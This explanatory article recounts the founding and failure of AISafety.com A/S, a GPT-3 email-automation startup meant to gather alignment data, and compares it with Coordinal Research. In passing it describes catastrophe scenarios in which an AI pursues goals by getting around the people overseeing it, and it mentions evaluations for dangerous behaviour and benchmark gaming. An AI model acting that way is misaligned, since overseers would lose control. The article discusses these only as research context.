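# AISafety.com, a failed alignment startup, and Søren Elverlin's retrospective on it

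## Why the company was founded and what it planned to do

AISafety.com A/S was a small Danish company that operated for 18 months, from late 2021 to April 2023. Its founder, the software developer Søren Elverlin, wanted to automate office work for other companies with GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and to use data from that work for research on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. In May 2023 Elverlin published a short post about the company's failure, *Retrospective* (2023), on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Nearly all the public information about the company comes from that post and his replies to readers, so the account of its motives, money and prospects is his own.

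Three things have been called AISafety.com. The oldest is an online reading group that Elverlin runs, and the company came out of that group. Since May 2024 the name has also belonged to a website that lists courses, jobs, funders and communities for people who want to work on AI safety. The launch announcement, *Resources for AI Safety* (2024), identifies Elverlin as the site's owner and funder.

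### Elverlin and the reading group

According to *About us*, the resource site's staff page, Elverlin read the Sequences in 2014, a long series of essays on reasoning and related subjects, mostly by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then set out to check whether the risk from AI was real. He founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain the next year. By early 2017 he was also hosting a weekly online discussion of AI safety papers, and the group has since met more than 300 times.

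According to the group's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, each meeting starts with introductions, and then the host summarises a paper for about 20 minutes. The summary goes on YouTube. Everyone then discusses the paper, and the group picks one for the following week. Authors sometimes attend when their work is discussed. By the summer of 2019, guests had included the economist Robin Hanson; Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI; and Eric Drexler, who had argued for thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. In *Q&A with Stuart Russell in AISafety.com Reading Group*, Elverlin announced a session at which Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would answer questions about his book *Human Compatible*.

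The reading group outlived the company and was still meeting every Thursday in autumn 2025. The assigned reading for *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327* was a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. For the next meeting, *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the host and a critic of the book prepared a joint presentation on one chapter. They had worked hard to understand each other but still disagreed about the conclusion.

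At some point in 2021, Elverlin and his colleagues closely read an essay by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity. He thought it made a "compelling argument for working with genuinely useful models", and credits it with inspiring them to set up a startup.

### Cotra's argument

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) begins with GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies. Certain prompts drew out hints that it could use this knowledge, and it seemed plausible that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. Cotra calls the model "narrowly superhuman" because it had the potential to outperform those people in that one domain.

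Yet people could not get GPT-3 to do everything it was capable of. A user who simply asked about a symptom, for example, would not get the best advice it could produce. OpenAI had trained it to predict how a text continues, and a plausible continuation of a health question on the internet is whatever a random user might write next.

The obvious remedy is more training, with people rating the model's answers. If those people know less about medicine than the model does, they will reward advice that sounds right to them, and they may mark down advice that is better than anything they would have thought of. Cotra asked how such people can get the model to give the best advice it can, and how they could tell that it was doing so.

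She thought these questions were a small version of the long-run alignment problem. If AI systems come to exceed nearly all people in nearly all domains, every human supervisor will be like a layman rating medical advice. She thought it would be better to practise on GPT-3, which was too weak to do catastrophic damage, than to face the problem for the first time with a system that could. She also expected more ordinary benefits, such as practical know-how about collecting human feedback and better AI assistants for the researchers who would have to deal with later systems.

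Cotra wanted projects to tackle what she called "fuzzy" tasks, such as writing advice, summaries or stories, for which nobody can write down a formula for a good result. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human but would not qualify, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and that signal is enough to train it. A project should normally fine-tune an existing large model, which means training it further on examples of one task or on feedback about it. Making the model bigger did not count. The result should also be "genuinely useful", because a task with no value to anyone was probably too easy to teach much about alignment.

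Her most concrete proposal was "sandwiching", in which researchers choose a task that some people do better than the model and others do worse. They then look for a way to help the less capable group train the model as well as the more capable group could. In one of her examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles. People who cannot program then try to train a model to the same standard, perhaps with help from other models that explain technical terms, or by splitting the judgement into small pieces that many people share. The experts stay out of this second round, but researchers can check whether the method worked by comparing its results with the experts' results, which would be impossible if the model surpassed everybody.

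Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on Cotra's draft with an objection that turned out to be important for anyone who wanted to build a company on it. He argued that making a system useful to real people takes a lot of engineering, most of it unrelated to alignment. To get good medical advice out of GPT-3, a team would have to do a lot of domain-specific work. It would also lose the freedom to try many techniques quickly, since it would have to keep delivering something that worked. Hubinger preferred that people work directly on getting GPT-3 to give truthful answers.

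Cotra replied that usefulness was only a test of whether researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the work of turning the model into a product. She pointed to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who had used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They had left out many things that a commercial summariser would need, including demonstrations by expert writers, but their model was still markedly more useful than raw GPT-3. She also worried that a call for honest answers would lead people to spend time correcting mistakes that anyone could spot. Hubinger accepted that last point and liked the summarisation paper, but he still expected the pitch to produce "a lot of useless product engineering".

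Cotra's reply works for a research team, which can stop as soon as the model shows some sign of being useful, but not for a company with customers. A client who pays for automation wants the login to work and the documents to come out right, and the company has to build all that before it gets any interesting data. By founding a startup, Elverlin and his colleagues took on the part of the work that Cotra had told researchers to leave alone.

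### The plan and the hypothesis

AISafety.com planned to use GPT-3 to automate certain business processes for other companies and, in exchange, get data it could use for alignment research. *Retrospective* does not explain why such data was relevant to alignment, and a reader asked about this in the comments.

Elverlin answered that, 18 months earlier, he had suspected that some of GPT-3's limitations were symptoms of "a general inability of LLMs [large language models] to reason strategically". He and his colleagues had noticed that certain office procedures require big-picture thinking, which he described as "kinda strategic if you squint", and that GPT-3 consistently failed to carry out these procedures the way people did.

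Elverlin gives the example of a customer who writes to ask whether a product can arrive before a certain date. The employee works out that it would narrowly miss the date, but also sees that the order could be very profitable. A sensible employee would then depart from the standard procedure, because the procedure exists to serve the business and here it is getting in the way. Elverlin's team could not get GPT-3 to do this. Strategic reasoning in his sense therefore means seeing the larger goal behind a procedure and departing from the procedure when doing so serves that goal.

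Elverlin said that the theory, if true, would have significant implications for alignment, in particular for estimates of when language models would become dangerous. He did not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Many accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a system that pursues a goal over a long period and gets around any obstacles, including the people in charge of it. A system that can only follow familiar procedures is unlikely to do this, however fluently it writes. If language models as a class lacked strategic reasoning, making them larger would not by itself make them dangerous in this way, and the danger would have to come from some other kind of system. If only GPT-3 had trouble with things like delivery dates, a larger model might overcome it within a year or two, and GPT-3's failures would be no reason for reassurance.

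The company hoped to learn more precisely where GPT-3's strategic limits lay by automating many processes, including these awkward ones and simpler or neighbouring ones. Another reader asked whether this resembled the work of ARC Evals, a team that was testing language models for dangerous abilities. Elverlin agreed that it did. He had thought some form of evaluation was one way the project might do some good. Data from real offices is much messier than a carefully constructed test, which he considered both an advantage and a disadvantage.

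There was a weakness in this design. A map of GPT-3's failures shows where one model fails. It cannot show whether a larger model would fail in the same places, and that was the point on which the estimates of danger depended. A very regular pattern of failure might have been suggestive, but to settle the matter the company needed a better model to compare with, and it had no way of making one. (When GPT-4 arrived in 2023, Elverlin tried it and gave up the theory.)

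The research had also drifted from Cotra's essay. She wanted to study models that outperform their supervisors, and in her example GPT-3 has more medical knowledge than the people judging it. Elverlin was most interested in tasks where the model did worse than an ordinary employee. The human operator supplied the right answer and could easily see that GPT-3 had missed it, so the problem of supervising a more capable model did not arise. There was also no sandwich, because no one involved was less capable than the model.

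The company did take from Cotra an insistence on real and valuable work, and a general interest in the gap between what a model does and what people want from it. That is a looser connection than the word "inspired" might suggest. Even so, the company's question, whether language models can reason strategically, mattered a great deal in 2021, and few people then had good evidence either way. But Cotra justified her programme as a way to practise oversight, and that argument does not apply to a project that measures a shortfall in ability. The company's research needed its own justification, and the only one on record is the theory Elverlin set out in the comments.

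The commercial plan also differed from Cotra's essay. In response to the complaint that her programme looked suspiciously like profit-seeking, she had argued in part that a business picks the easiest tasks it can sell, whereas her researchers would look for hard ones. AISafety.com would have to do both, because its customers would pay for processes that GPT-3 could handle, but its research depended on finding ones it couldn't.

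### People, money and secrecy

In early 2021 Elverlin began to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive sooner than he had thought, and he started preparing to leave a comfortable job as a software developer. He did not feel competent enough to work directly on technical alignment, so he set himself the more modest aims of building capacity, improving his own skills and finding some way to contribute. A software business suited him because it would use the skills he already had.

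The founding team was Elverlin, Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles. Elverlin invested 420,000 Danish kroner of his own money (55,000 US dollars, by his figure), took no salary and paid the others modestly. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that has since announced its closure, provided another $50,000. EA Funds, the organisation behind it, describes its niche as small, early and speculative projects, and counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average is a little over $40,000, so the company's grant was fairly typical. The two amounts came to about $105,000 for 18 months, which is very little for a company with four people and a product to build.

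Nobody involved seems to have thought that success was likely. In November 2021 Elverlin put the probability at 20%, and his colleagues agreed. In the application to his funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, he estimated a 60% chance of failure, which leaves up to 40% for success. The two estimates may be consistent, because he reports that his confidence grew in the spring of 2022 and does not say when he made the second one. He also does not say what would have counted as success in either case. A profitable business with dull data might have counted as a success in one estimate and a failure in the other, and some outcomes may have counted as neither.

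From the outset, Elverlin tried to keep the company as quiet as he could without setting off the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. He did this because he had a "strong deontological aversion to increasing AI capabilities", meaning that he considered it wrong in itself to make AI systems able to do more, even if good came of it.

Elverlin does not say what harm he had in mind. His company was not going to train larger models, so he was probably worried that a small firm visibly making money by automating office work with GPT-3 would encourage other people to invest in language models. Cotra had considered the same worry and mostly set it aside because of a rough calculation. The world was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about a hundred times as much as on the kind of alignment work she was proposing. A dollar spent on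 her programme would therefore have to attract about a hundred dollars of extra investment in AI before it sped up AI in the same proportion as it added to alignment. She thought this unlikely because investors were already so excited. She conceded that an exciting demonstration spurs far more investment than a written argument does, and that this made her somewhat less enthusiastic.

Cotra's calculation could do little to persuade someone with Elverlin's view, because it concerns how large the harm would be and he objected to doing the harm at all. Still, his rule allowed him to build on GPT-3, pay OpenAI to use it and sell the results, as long as he did not advertise. By Cotra's figures, publicity from one four-person company in Denmark would have made almost no difference.

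Elverlin writes that the decision to keep quiet "significantly complicated fundraising and customer acquisition". Investors and customers both need to know what a company does before they will give it money. He does not mention any particular investor or client that the company lost this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. But secrecy made it harder to find customers, which he says is probably his weak point.

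## From the first customer to closure, 2022 to April 2023

### The preliminary project

In the spring of 2022 a personal contact helped Elverlin win a contract with a large company that wished to remain anonymous. The company, the only customer he mentions, paid $1,300 a month. Elverlin does not say how long the payments lasted, but even a full year of them would have come to $15,600, or about 15% of what he and the Long-Term Future Fund had put in. Both sides saw the contract as a preliminary project, and the client seemed eager for the larger one that was supposed to follow.

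The job was to check several Word documents that followed a standard only loosely. Such documents are hard for ordinary software to check because the program needs a rule for each variation, and the programmer may not learn of a variation until the program fails on it. For example, if each document had to include a delivery address, one person might rename the heading and another might put the address in a table. Elverlin does not describe the documents in that much detail, but he says the work took longer than he expected, mainly because he discovered some of the requirements late.

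He built the checker as a plugin for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, using a Microsoft toolkit called VSTO. According to Microsoft, a VSTO plugin can add features to an Office program, change what the user sees, and automate tasks such as opening a Word document or sending an email. The client's staff could presumably check documents without leaving Outlook, where they received them.

Elverlin writes that the product "relied solely on a large language model for code-generation". This most likely means that a model helped to write the plugin, but the finished plugin checked documents without one. If so, GPT-3 was not doing an employee's work, which would explain why the project produced none of the data the company wanted for its research on where GPT-3 departs from what a human employee would do.

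The client was very satisfied in the end. Elverlin had treated the project mainly as a way to build trust, and by that standard it worked.

Meanwhile the team was shrinking. The early contract made Robert Miles's role redundant, and he and the company parted amicably. Elverlin does not say what the role was, but it probably involved finding clients or money, since signing one client made it unnecessary. About half a year later, Timothy Aris left after he was offered a PhD place. Elverlin and Volkan Erdogan were left to build a much more ambitious product than the first, with a little help from two people Elverlin names only as Berk and Ali.

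### How the full project was meant to work

The full project would carry out business processes in response to incoming emails. Several fine-tuned GPT-3 models would handle each email in stages, and each prompt would contain as much context as possible.

OpenAI had just made fine-tuning easy. *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), published the month after Elverlin made his first forecast, announced that developers could train their own version of the model with one command and a file of examples. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to see some benefit, and each doubling tended to improve quality by a similar amount. One customer had raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%. Another, the tax service Keeper Tax, used its version to classify transactions and added about 500 new examples a week.

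The company's first practical target was a shared mailbox, an address such as support@ or info@ that a group of employees read and answer together. A reply from any of them appears to come from the common address, according to Microsoft's *Shared mailboxes in Exchange Online*. Somebody has to decide who should deal with each new message. Elverlin wanted the software to sort the messages and delegate the tasks to members of the department.

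He does not list the stages, but one model might have classified the email as an order, a complaint or a question about an invoice. A second might have used the email, that label and a description of who does what in the department to pick a person. A third might have written a line for that person about what the customer needed. Old messages from the same mailbox, with a record of who handled each one, could have supplied the training examples.

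In such a system, fine-tuning on past examples could teach the model that questions about invoices usually go to a certain colleague. Facts too recent to be in those examples, such as that the colleague is on holiday this week or that the customer complained yesterday about the same invoice, would have to go in the prompt, but GPT-3 could take in only a few pages of text at once. OpenAI advertised shorter prompts as an advantage of fine-tuning, because they cost less and ran faster. Elverlin still wanted long prompts, which makes sense if the hard part of office work is knowing the circumstances.

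Working in stages makes each task simpler, but it also lets errors accumulate. If three models all have to be right, and their mistakes are independent, models that are each right 83% of the time will produce a correct result for only 57% of messages. Models that are each right 95% of the time will do so for 86%. That might be tolerable for sorting mail, since a colleague who gets the wrong message can pass it on. Elverlin's initial experiments suggested that this process could probably be automated, but he gives no accuracy figures.

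### Getting into the mailbox

Much of the difficulty lay outside the language models. Elverlin writes that he and his colleagues knew certain technologies, such as OAuth and parts of Azure, less well than they had thought.

OAuth is a standard that lets software get limited access to an account on another system without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing the password instead. The outside software has to store it, usually in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. The owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. Anyone who breaks into one of those programs gets the password and everything it protects.

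Under OAuth, the outside software requests permission from the account's owner, who logs in to a separate authorisation server and approves the request. The software then receives proof of the approval and exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that grants particular permissions for a limited time. It sends this token each time it reads or moves something. When the token expires, the software has to get another.

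This is harder for a mail sorter, which has to work when nobody is there to log in. Hardt allows the software either to hold a second credential, used only to obtain new access tokens, or to act under an arrangement the client made beforehand with the authorisation server. The developer has to choose the right method, request the right permissions and handle every way a token can fail. With Microsoft's shared mailboxes, permission to open a mailbox and change its contents does not include permission to send mail from it.

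Microsoft was also phasing out the easier alternative, which for years had let programs into its hosted email service by sending a username and password with every request. According to Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online*, the company switched this method off for most customers from October 2022, and early in 2023 for those who had obtained extensions. Developers whose software read mail this way had to move to OAuth. Elverlin does not mention the change or say which email service his client used. But if the client used Microsoft's, as the work on Outlook and Azure suggests, Elverlin's company was building its mail software while Microsoft was switching the simpler method off.

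Azure, the other technology Elverlin names, is Microsoft's public cloud platform. It rents out computing power, storage and networking, among other services, according to TechTarget's *What is Microsoft Azure and how does it work?* The first product, a plugin, had run inside Outlook on the computer of an employee who was presumably already logged in. Software that responds to every incoming email has to run at all hours, even when nobody has Outlook open. Building the plugin had therefore taught the team little about hosting the full project or giving it access to the mail.

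A reader told Elverlin that they had run into similar problems and thought them very common. Another developer's essay, *Does OAuth2 have a usability problem?*, argues that it does. It points out that one popular login library has 538 separate modules for different services, most of which probably use OAuth, and compares this with web browsing, where nobody needs 90 browsers to visit 90 websites.

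Elverlin tried hiring freelance consultants through Upwork, with mixed results, and the hiring took more time than he had expected. The company eventually had something to show users, and it published the code for both the plugin and the Azure system on GitHub. But this was the kind of engineering that Hubinger had warned about in his comments on Cotra's essay. It took a great deal of the two-person company's time, and the company learned nothing from it about how language models reason.

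### The delivery-date example

Elverlin describes two kinds of process that GPT-3 could not replicate, those where common sense required departing from the procedure and those where doing so would bring in more value. An employee who forwards an invoice to Anna's replacement, because Anna left last week, is using common sense. The delivery-date case, in which GPT-3 would not depart from the procedure for a valuable order, is of the second kind and more plausibly involves strategy.

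Suppose the customer wants a machine by Friday, and standard delivery would bring it on Monday. The procedure is to offer Monday. But this customer normally spends a few hundred dollars, and the machine costs $50,000, so a good employee would call the warehouse, look up the price of a courier or ask a manager for an exception.

GPT-3 could have gone wrong at several steps. It had to work out the arrival date, recognize that the miss was narrow, notice the size of the order, connect that to the reason the company has a delivery procedure, and come up with an action the procedure didn't mention. Only the last two steps look much like strategic reasoning. A model that gets the date wrong or overlooks the price will send the same polite refusal as one that understands the situation but can't think of an action beyond the rule.

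The training could also have produced this result. If the models learned from an office's past emails, nearly all the examples would have shown employees following the procedure. If one message in 200 called for an exception, a set of 100 examples would more likely than not contain none, and a model trained on it would have learned to stick to the rule. Elverlin does not say whether he tried the delivery question on a fine-tuned model or on the ordinary GPT-3.

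It is also unclear whether GPT-3 lacked the ability to find the better answer or had the ability but did not apply it. Elverlin's term, "misalignment effect", suggests the latter, much as Cotra thought GPT-3 had medical knowledge that it did not normally use. Elverlin could have checked this by asking GPT-3 directly whether a $50,000 order justifies paying for a courier. If it answered yes but still turned the customer away when handling the email, it had the ability, whereas if it could not answer even the direct question, it did not. He does not report a test like this.

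He also does not report how many processes the team tried, how often GPT-3 failed, how the prompts read or how often human employees made the exception themselves. He mentions "formal experiments" only to explain why they had become unlikely to find anything interesting. His evidence is therefore the impression of people who had worked closely with the model and saw it fail in a consistent way. That is decent evidence that GPT-3, as they used it, handled exceptions badly, and reason enough to look further. But it shows very little about why GPT-3 failed, which the theory about language models in general depended on.

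### The client's own project

The larger threat to the company came from the client's business automation department, which at some point tried to place itself between AISafety.com's software and the employees who would use it. Elverlin objected because he saw this as a considerable threat. He describes the dispute as a political battle he was "destined to lose", and he lost it. Shortly afterwards he found out that the department had started an internal project to build the same thing.

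Elverlin does not explain why the arrangement was so dangerous, but a small supplier has obvious reasons to worry when a department stands between it and its users. The department hears the users' complaints and requests first, and it learns what the product does and which parts matter. AISafety.com also wanted records of how employees handled their email for its research, and the department could control access to those too. The department's own job was automation, so it had reason to see the company as a competitor from the start.

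When Elverlin and his colleagues presented their system, the end users were enthusiastic. The decision rested with someone he calls the "procurement champion", apparently the person at the client who was supposed to see the purchase through. The champion said he did not have time to decide and kept stalling for a month, until Elverlin concluded that the client would choose its internal project. Elverlin says he was right but does not say how he found out.

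Only Elverlin's side of the story is public, and the client's side is hard to get because the client is anonymous. The client may have had reasons he never heard. A large company might well hesitate to let a two-person supplier handle its correspondence, or to send customers' emails to OpenAI, however much its staff liked the demonstration. His account does show that the users' enthusiasm was not enough to get a contract. He found the setback demoralising.

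### Microsoft, GPT-4 and the decision to stop

Around the same time, Elverlin saw that Microsoft was preparing a major effort to put language models into Office. He does not name a product, but he very probably meant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft (2023) announced on 16 March. Copilot would use language models, including OpenAI's new GPT-4, in Word, Excel, Outlook and the other Office programs. In Outlook, it would summarise long email threads and draft replies. A separate chat feature would answer questions using a company's emails, documents, calendars and meetings.

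Copilot differed somewhat from AISafety.com's product. Microsoft announced it as an assistant for an individual user, who would decide what to keep and what to discard, and did not mention sorting a shared mailbox or delegating tasks. Elverlin thought Microsoft was unlikely to match the customisation he could offer, but he expected its presence to make it harder for his company to turn a profit.

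Microsoft's Copilot already had access to each customer's mail and files, and it automatically followed the customer's existing security rules. AISafety.com needed the same information to fill its prompts, but had struggled to get access to it for even one client. Microsoft also promised that people could automate repetitive tasks through its Power Platform, a set of tools for building business software, which would help an internal department like the one that had just beaten Elverlin. Still, when Elverlin was judging Copilot as a competitor in March 2023, his client could not yet buy it, because Microsoft was testing it with a small group of customers and had not announced a price.

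OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same week, and Elverlin tried it on the problem that GPT-3 had failed to solve. He concluded that the effect probably did not reflect any significant difference in strategic reasoning and was more likely caused by GPT-3's limited capabilities. In later replies to readers, he called his theory "now falsified". He does not describe the tests. Unless he had early access to GPT-4, he had about a month to run them before he closed the business.

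An informal test can be stronger evidence here than with GPT-3, because a single language model that reasons strategically is enough to refute the claim that none can. If GPT-4 repeatedly answered that the valuable order justified an exception, without a hint in the prompt, the strong form of the theory was wrong. His explanation of GPT-3's failures is less well supported. OpenAI had made GPT-4 more capable, but had also trained it with human feedback to do what users ask. Some of the improvement may have come from that training, in which case GPT-3 may have had more of the ability than it showed.

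By mid-April 2023, Elverlin saw three major obstacles. The main customer was not going to commit, the business model looked uncompetitive beside Microsoft's plans, and the alignment data was unpromising. Another client could have replaced this one, and the company might have found a niche for a specialised product that Microsoft left open. But the company had meant to sell automation to get data. Elverlin no longer expected to learn much from that data, so he decided to discontinue business operations.

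Elverlin published the retrospective on 12 May, about four weeks later. He thought AISafety.com A/S would probably make "a substantial pivot" and might still contribute in some other way.

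## The lessons and how well they hold up

### What Elverlin concluded

Elverlin blames the failure on fast progress in language models and on the ordinary difficulty of startups. Startup books advise against founding a company alone. AISafety.com had four people on paper, but he carried a disproportionate share of the work and responsibility, and he thinks this should have warned him. Keeping the company quiet made it harder to raise money and find customers. Selling was probably his weak point, and he felt he somewhat lacked the "metis" (practical know-how gained from experience) that startups require. He does think he became considerably more skilled, which had been one of his aims from the start.

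The lessons about workload and selling may be connected. If Robert Miles's job had been to find clients or money, his departure left that work to a founder who was already doing too much and thinks he is bad at sales.

Elverlin also writes that each external obstacle was hard to predict, although he could have foreseen that there would be some. A venture can be likely to fail even when no single threat looks serious. If a company faces five independent obstacles, each with a 25% chance of making it fail, its chance of getting past all five is 24%. That is close to the 20% chance he gave his own company in November 2021.

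Elverlin is a little generous to himself about the individual obstacles, though. He had left his job because he thought advanced AI might arrive sooner than he had expected. If so, there was a good chance a much better model than GPT-3 would come out while the company was running. A better model could have improved his mail sorter, but it would also have made a rival sorter easier to build and research on GPT-3's limits less interesting. His theory gave him some reason to expect the next model to fail in the same way, but he could not rely on a theory he still wanted to test.

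### Failing sooner

A reader commented on the post that a business wants its problem solved and does not care how. The reader suggested that Elverlin could have tested demand with a Wizard of Oz prototype, in which people secretly do the work the software is meant to do. Elverlin replied that this might have been feasible, but speed was a big part of what he was offering. In retrospect, he thought he could have told the client to expect slower service for the first couple of months, and the client would probably have agreed. The company might then have "failed faster", which he considers highly desirable.

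The idea had more merit than the exchange showed. Someone from AISafety.com would have read the shared mailbox and forwarded each message to the right person. A person can log in with an ordinary account, so the team could have postponed setting up unattended access, which caused so much trouble with OAuth. The client's automation department might also have revealed its intentions before anyone built the Azure system.

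The trial would also have produced research data, since the company could have compared what a person did with each email to what GPT-3 proposed. The comparison would have been imperfect, because an outsider does not know the client's business well enough to judge when a valuable order justifies bending a rule. The company would have had to drop the secrecy, because the client needed to know that outsiders were reading its customers' emails.

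### Thinking bigger

Another reader argued that to succeed, a startup should think big and raise a lot of money, because small efforts are inefficient and venture capitalists know that returns require a minimum scale. The consultancy AE Studio later made a similar complaint in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024). It had seen AI safety founders raise "too little, too late" and then spend time fundraising when they could have been working on alignment.

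The company's accounts support this advice. At $1,300 a month, the first contract would have taken nearly seven years to bring in the $105,000 that Elverlin and the Long-Term Future Fund had put in. If the company spent all of that money over 18 months, it spent about $5,800 a month and needed four or five such clients to break even, with Elverlin still working unpaid. More money could have paid for a salesperson and an engineer who already knew Azure.

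But Elverlin did not want to advance AI capabilities, and large investors would have made that harder to avoid. They expect a company to grow, which is hard without the publicity he was avoiding.

AE Studio answers such worries by arguing that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so whatever a safety startup adds to capabilities is negligible. It also cites its own survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. However, the survey was about research, and Elverlin was worried about a commercial product. Like Cotra's calculation, AE Studio's answer also does not address an objection of principle. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Lukas Petersson multiplies the size of a founder's effect on the world by its direction, and thinks that some people care so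 much about direction that they neglect size. Elverlin seems to have done so knowingly.

More money would also have made it harder to stop. When GPT-4 undermined the theory, Elverlin could close the business because the money at stake was his own and a charity's. Investors who had put in a few million dollars might well have wanted the company to keep selling mail automation, whether or not it helped alignment.

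### Two separate failures

Elverlin lists his three final obstacles without ranking them. Judging from his account, the business case and the research case failed for unrelated reasons. GPT-4 ended the research case. The client's preference for its own project ended the business case, and Microsoft's plans made it less attractive to look for another client.

A signed contract would therefore not have saved the research. If the procurement champion had said yes in March 2023, AISafety.com would have had users, income and a steady supply of emails. But it would have been mapping the limits of a model that OpenAI had just surpassed, to test a theory that Elverlin no longer believed. If GPT-4 had failed on the delivery-date problem, the theory would have survived, and he could have applied for another grant to pursue it without a customer.

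The research seems to have depended less on the business than the team had planned. The first contract produced no relevant data and the full project never went into service, yet the team still noticed the effect it wanted to study. It could have written down 50 cases like the delivery date, asked experienced office workers what they would do, and tested each new model on them. That would have cost very little, but the list would have missed cases that occur in real mailboxes and that nobody thought to write down.

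A working product might have eased the conflict between selling GPT-3's abilities and studying its failures, because each mistake that employees corrected would have been a data point. If a mailbox received 100 messages a day and one in 200 called for an exception, the company would have collected about 125 such cases in a working year. But it first had to build and sell a product that handled the other 199 messages reliably, and it never did. Better models would have made the product easier to sell but left fewer failures to study.

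### A comparison with Coordinal

Ronak Mehta, who founded Coordinal Research with Jacques Thibodeau, had some of the same trouble three years later. He wound the company down in 2026 and gave his reasons in May. Coordinal aimed to automate AI safety research. A researcher might ask its software to replicate a published result with one change. The software would set up an isolated computing environment, write the code, run the experiments and return a report, with a record of its steps for people to check.

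Coordinal's grant applications in early 2025 failed, but it raised $125,000 from investors. Mehta later parted with Thibodeau and then with a second co-founder. At the start of 2026 he made a last push to improve the system's score on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR. A score of 1 matches a reference solution. In one month, and with about $30,000 of computing, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, excluding outliers. It reliably got real results on six of the seven tasks, without gaming the scoring, and did significantly better than the reference on three. The underlying model was Claude Sonnet 4, so Mehta could not attribute the improvement to a newer model.

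Mehta was also building an app that any researcher could use. In February he showed it to a friend, who could not figure out the interface. It had too many settings, and it was unclear how big a project should be. By then Mehta was burned out, and he decided to stop unless somebody funded him. He had sent a one-year budget of $1 million to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It turned him down in April because he had too little research experience. By May, newer models matched or beat his benchmark results.

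Coordinal most resembled AISafety.com in that larger companies built much the same things. Elverlin expected to compete with Microsoft, and Mehta watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, take over the functions of one Coordinal tool after another. Both men also did too much themselves. Mehta says he was building the organisation, doing the research engineering and running the cloud infrastructure. He wishes he had produced results that outsiders could judge, such as the benchmark scores, six to ten months earlier, much as Elverlin wishes he had failed faster.

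Elverlin treats a one-man effort as a warning sign, whereas Mehta thinks the advice to find a co-founder is partly a way for investors to reduce their risk. Mehta says he should have ended both partnerships sooner or worked alone from the beginning.

Mehta's view of money is closer to that of the reader who told Elverlin to think big. He suspects that a small grant can do more harm than good, because it keeps a founder trying without paying for what the work requires. He later explained that one potential funder passed because he would not, as a point of pride, estimate how much his project would reduce the risk from AI. He now thinks he should have compromised. Still, even the full million would not have stopped Anthropic from adding the same features to its own product.

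Coordinal Research's funding pitch is a small test of Elverlin's claim that particular obstacles are hard to foresee. It named four likely causes of failure: the limits of current models, a shortage of computing power, sceptical researchers and the danger of advancing capabilities. To deal with the last, Coordinal planned to keep its core system private and admit only vetted alignment researchers, which resembles Elverlin's secrecy. The founders were confident they could persuade grantmakers to support them within three months. The list left out two problems that did much to cause its failure, not winning grants and competition from the AI companies. Elverlin's claim looks right in this case, although two founders' accounts of their own failures cannot show how common either problem is.

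### Whether AI safety needs more startups

Mehta came away pessimistic about starting organisations under current funding conditions. Others want many more safety companies. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026), companies seldom invest in safety for ethical reasons, but they do invest when lawsuits, fines or nervous investors make carelessness expensive. Safety could then become a large business, as cybersecurity did when breaches grew costly. The essay also argues that charities are fragile because they depend on a few funders. The FTX Future Fund's collapse in 2022 ended a programme that had given about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months.

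The essay also argues that revenue keeps people honest, because customers quickly show whether a product is useful, whereas a charity can go on pleasing its funders even if its work is not useful. AISafety.com's experience fits this poorly. The client wanted the automation enough to start building its own, so the lost sale did not show a lack of demand. Revenue also could not have shown whether Elverlin's theory about language models was true.

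In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn (2026) makes a narrower case for companies like his own, Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. He thinks a safety company makes sense only if improving the product for customers also makes the most advanced AI safer, and if what the company learns today carries over to much more capable systems. He considers tools that monitor AI agents the most obvious candidate. A business can also get real-world data that researchers would struggle to obtain otherwise, which was Elverlin's reason for founding one. But AISafety.com would have failed Hobbhahn's first condition, because a better mail sorter makes no AI system safer. All the safety value had to come from the data.

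The main criticism of such companies is that commercial pressure erodes their original aims. OpenAI, the usual example, began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to safety and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. The 2026 essay quotes the charity founder Kat Woods, who thinks non-profits distort incentives slightly and for-profits distort them massively, because customers rarely care whether their purchases improve the world.

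A year earlier, Coordinal's other founder had put the question to LessWrong readers in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* (Thibodeau, 2025), which described getting opposite verdicts on the same idea, sometimes from the same person a month apart. One commenter replied that, as far as he could tell, every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, so there were "too many companies, not too few". He then limited this claim to general-purpose frontier AI companies and said that narrow ones with almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably beneficial, aUnit that would have included AISafety.com. Another commenter suggested that safety-minded founders end up in the dangerous areas because they expect powerful AI before other people do, and the most profitable way to use that foresight is to build it.

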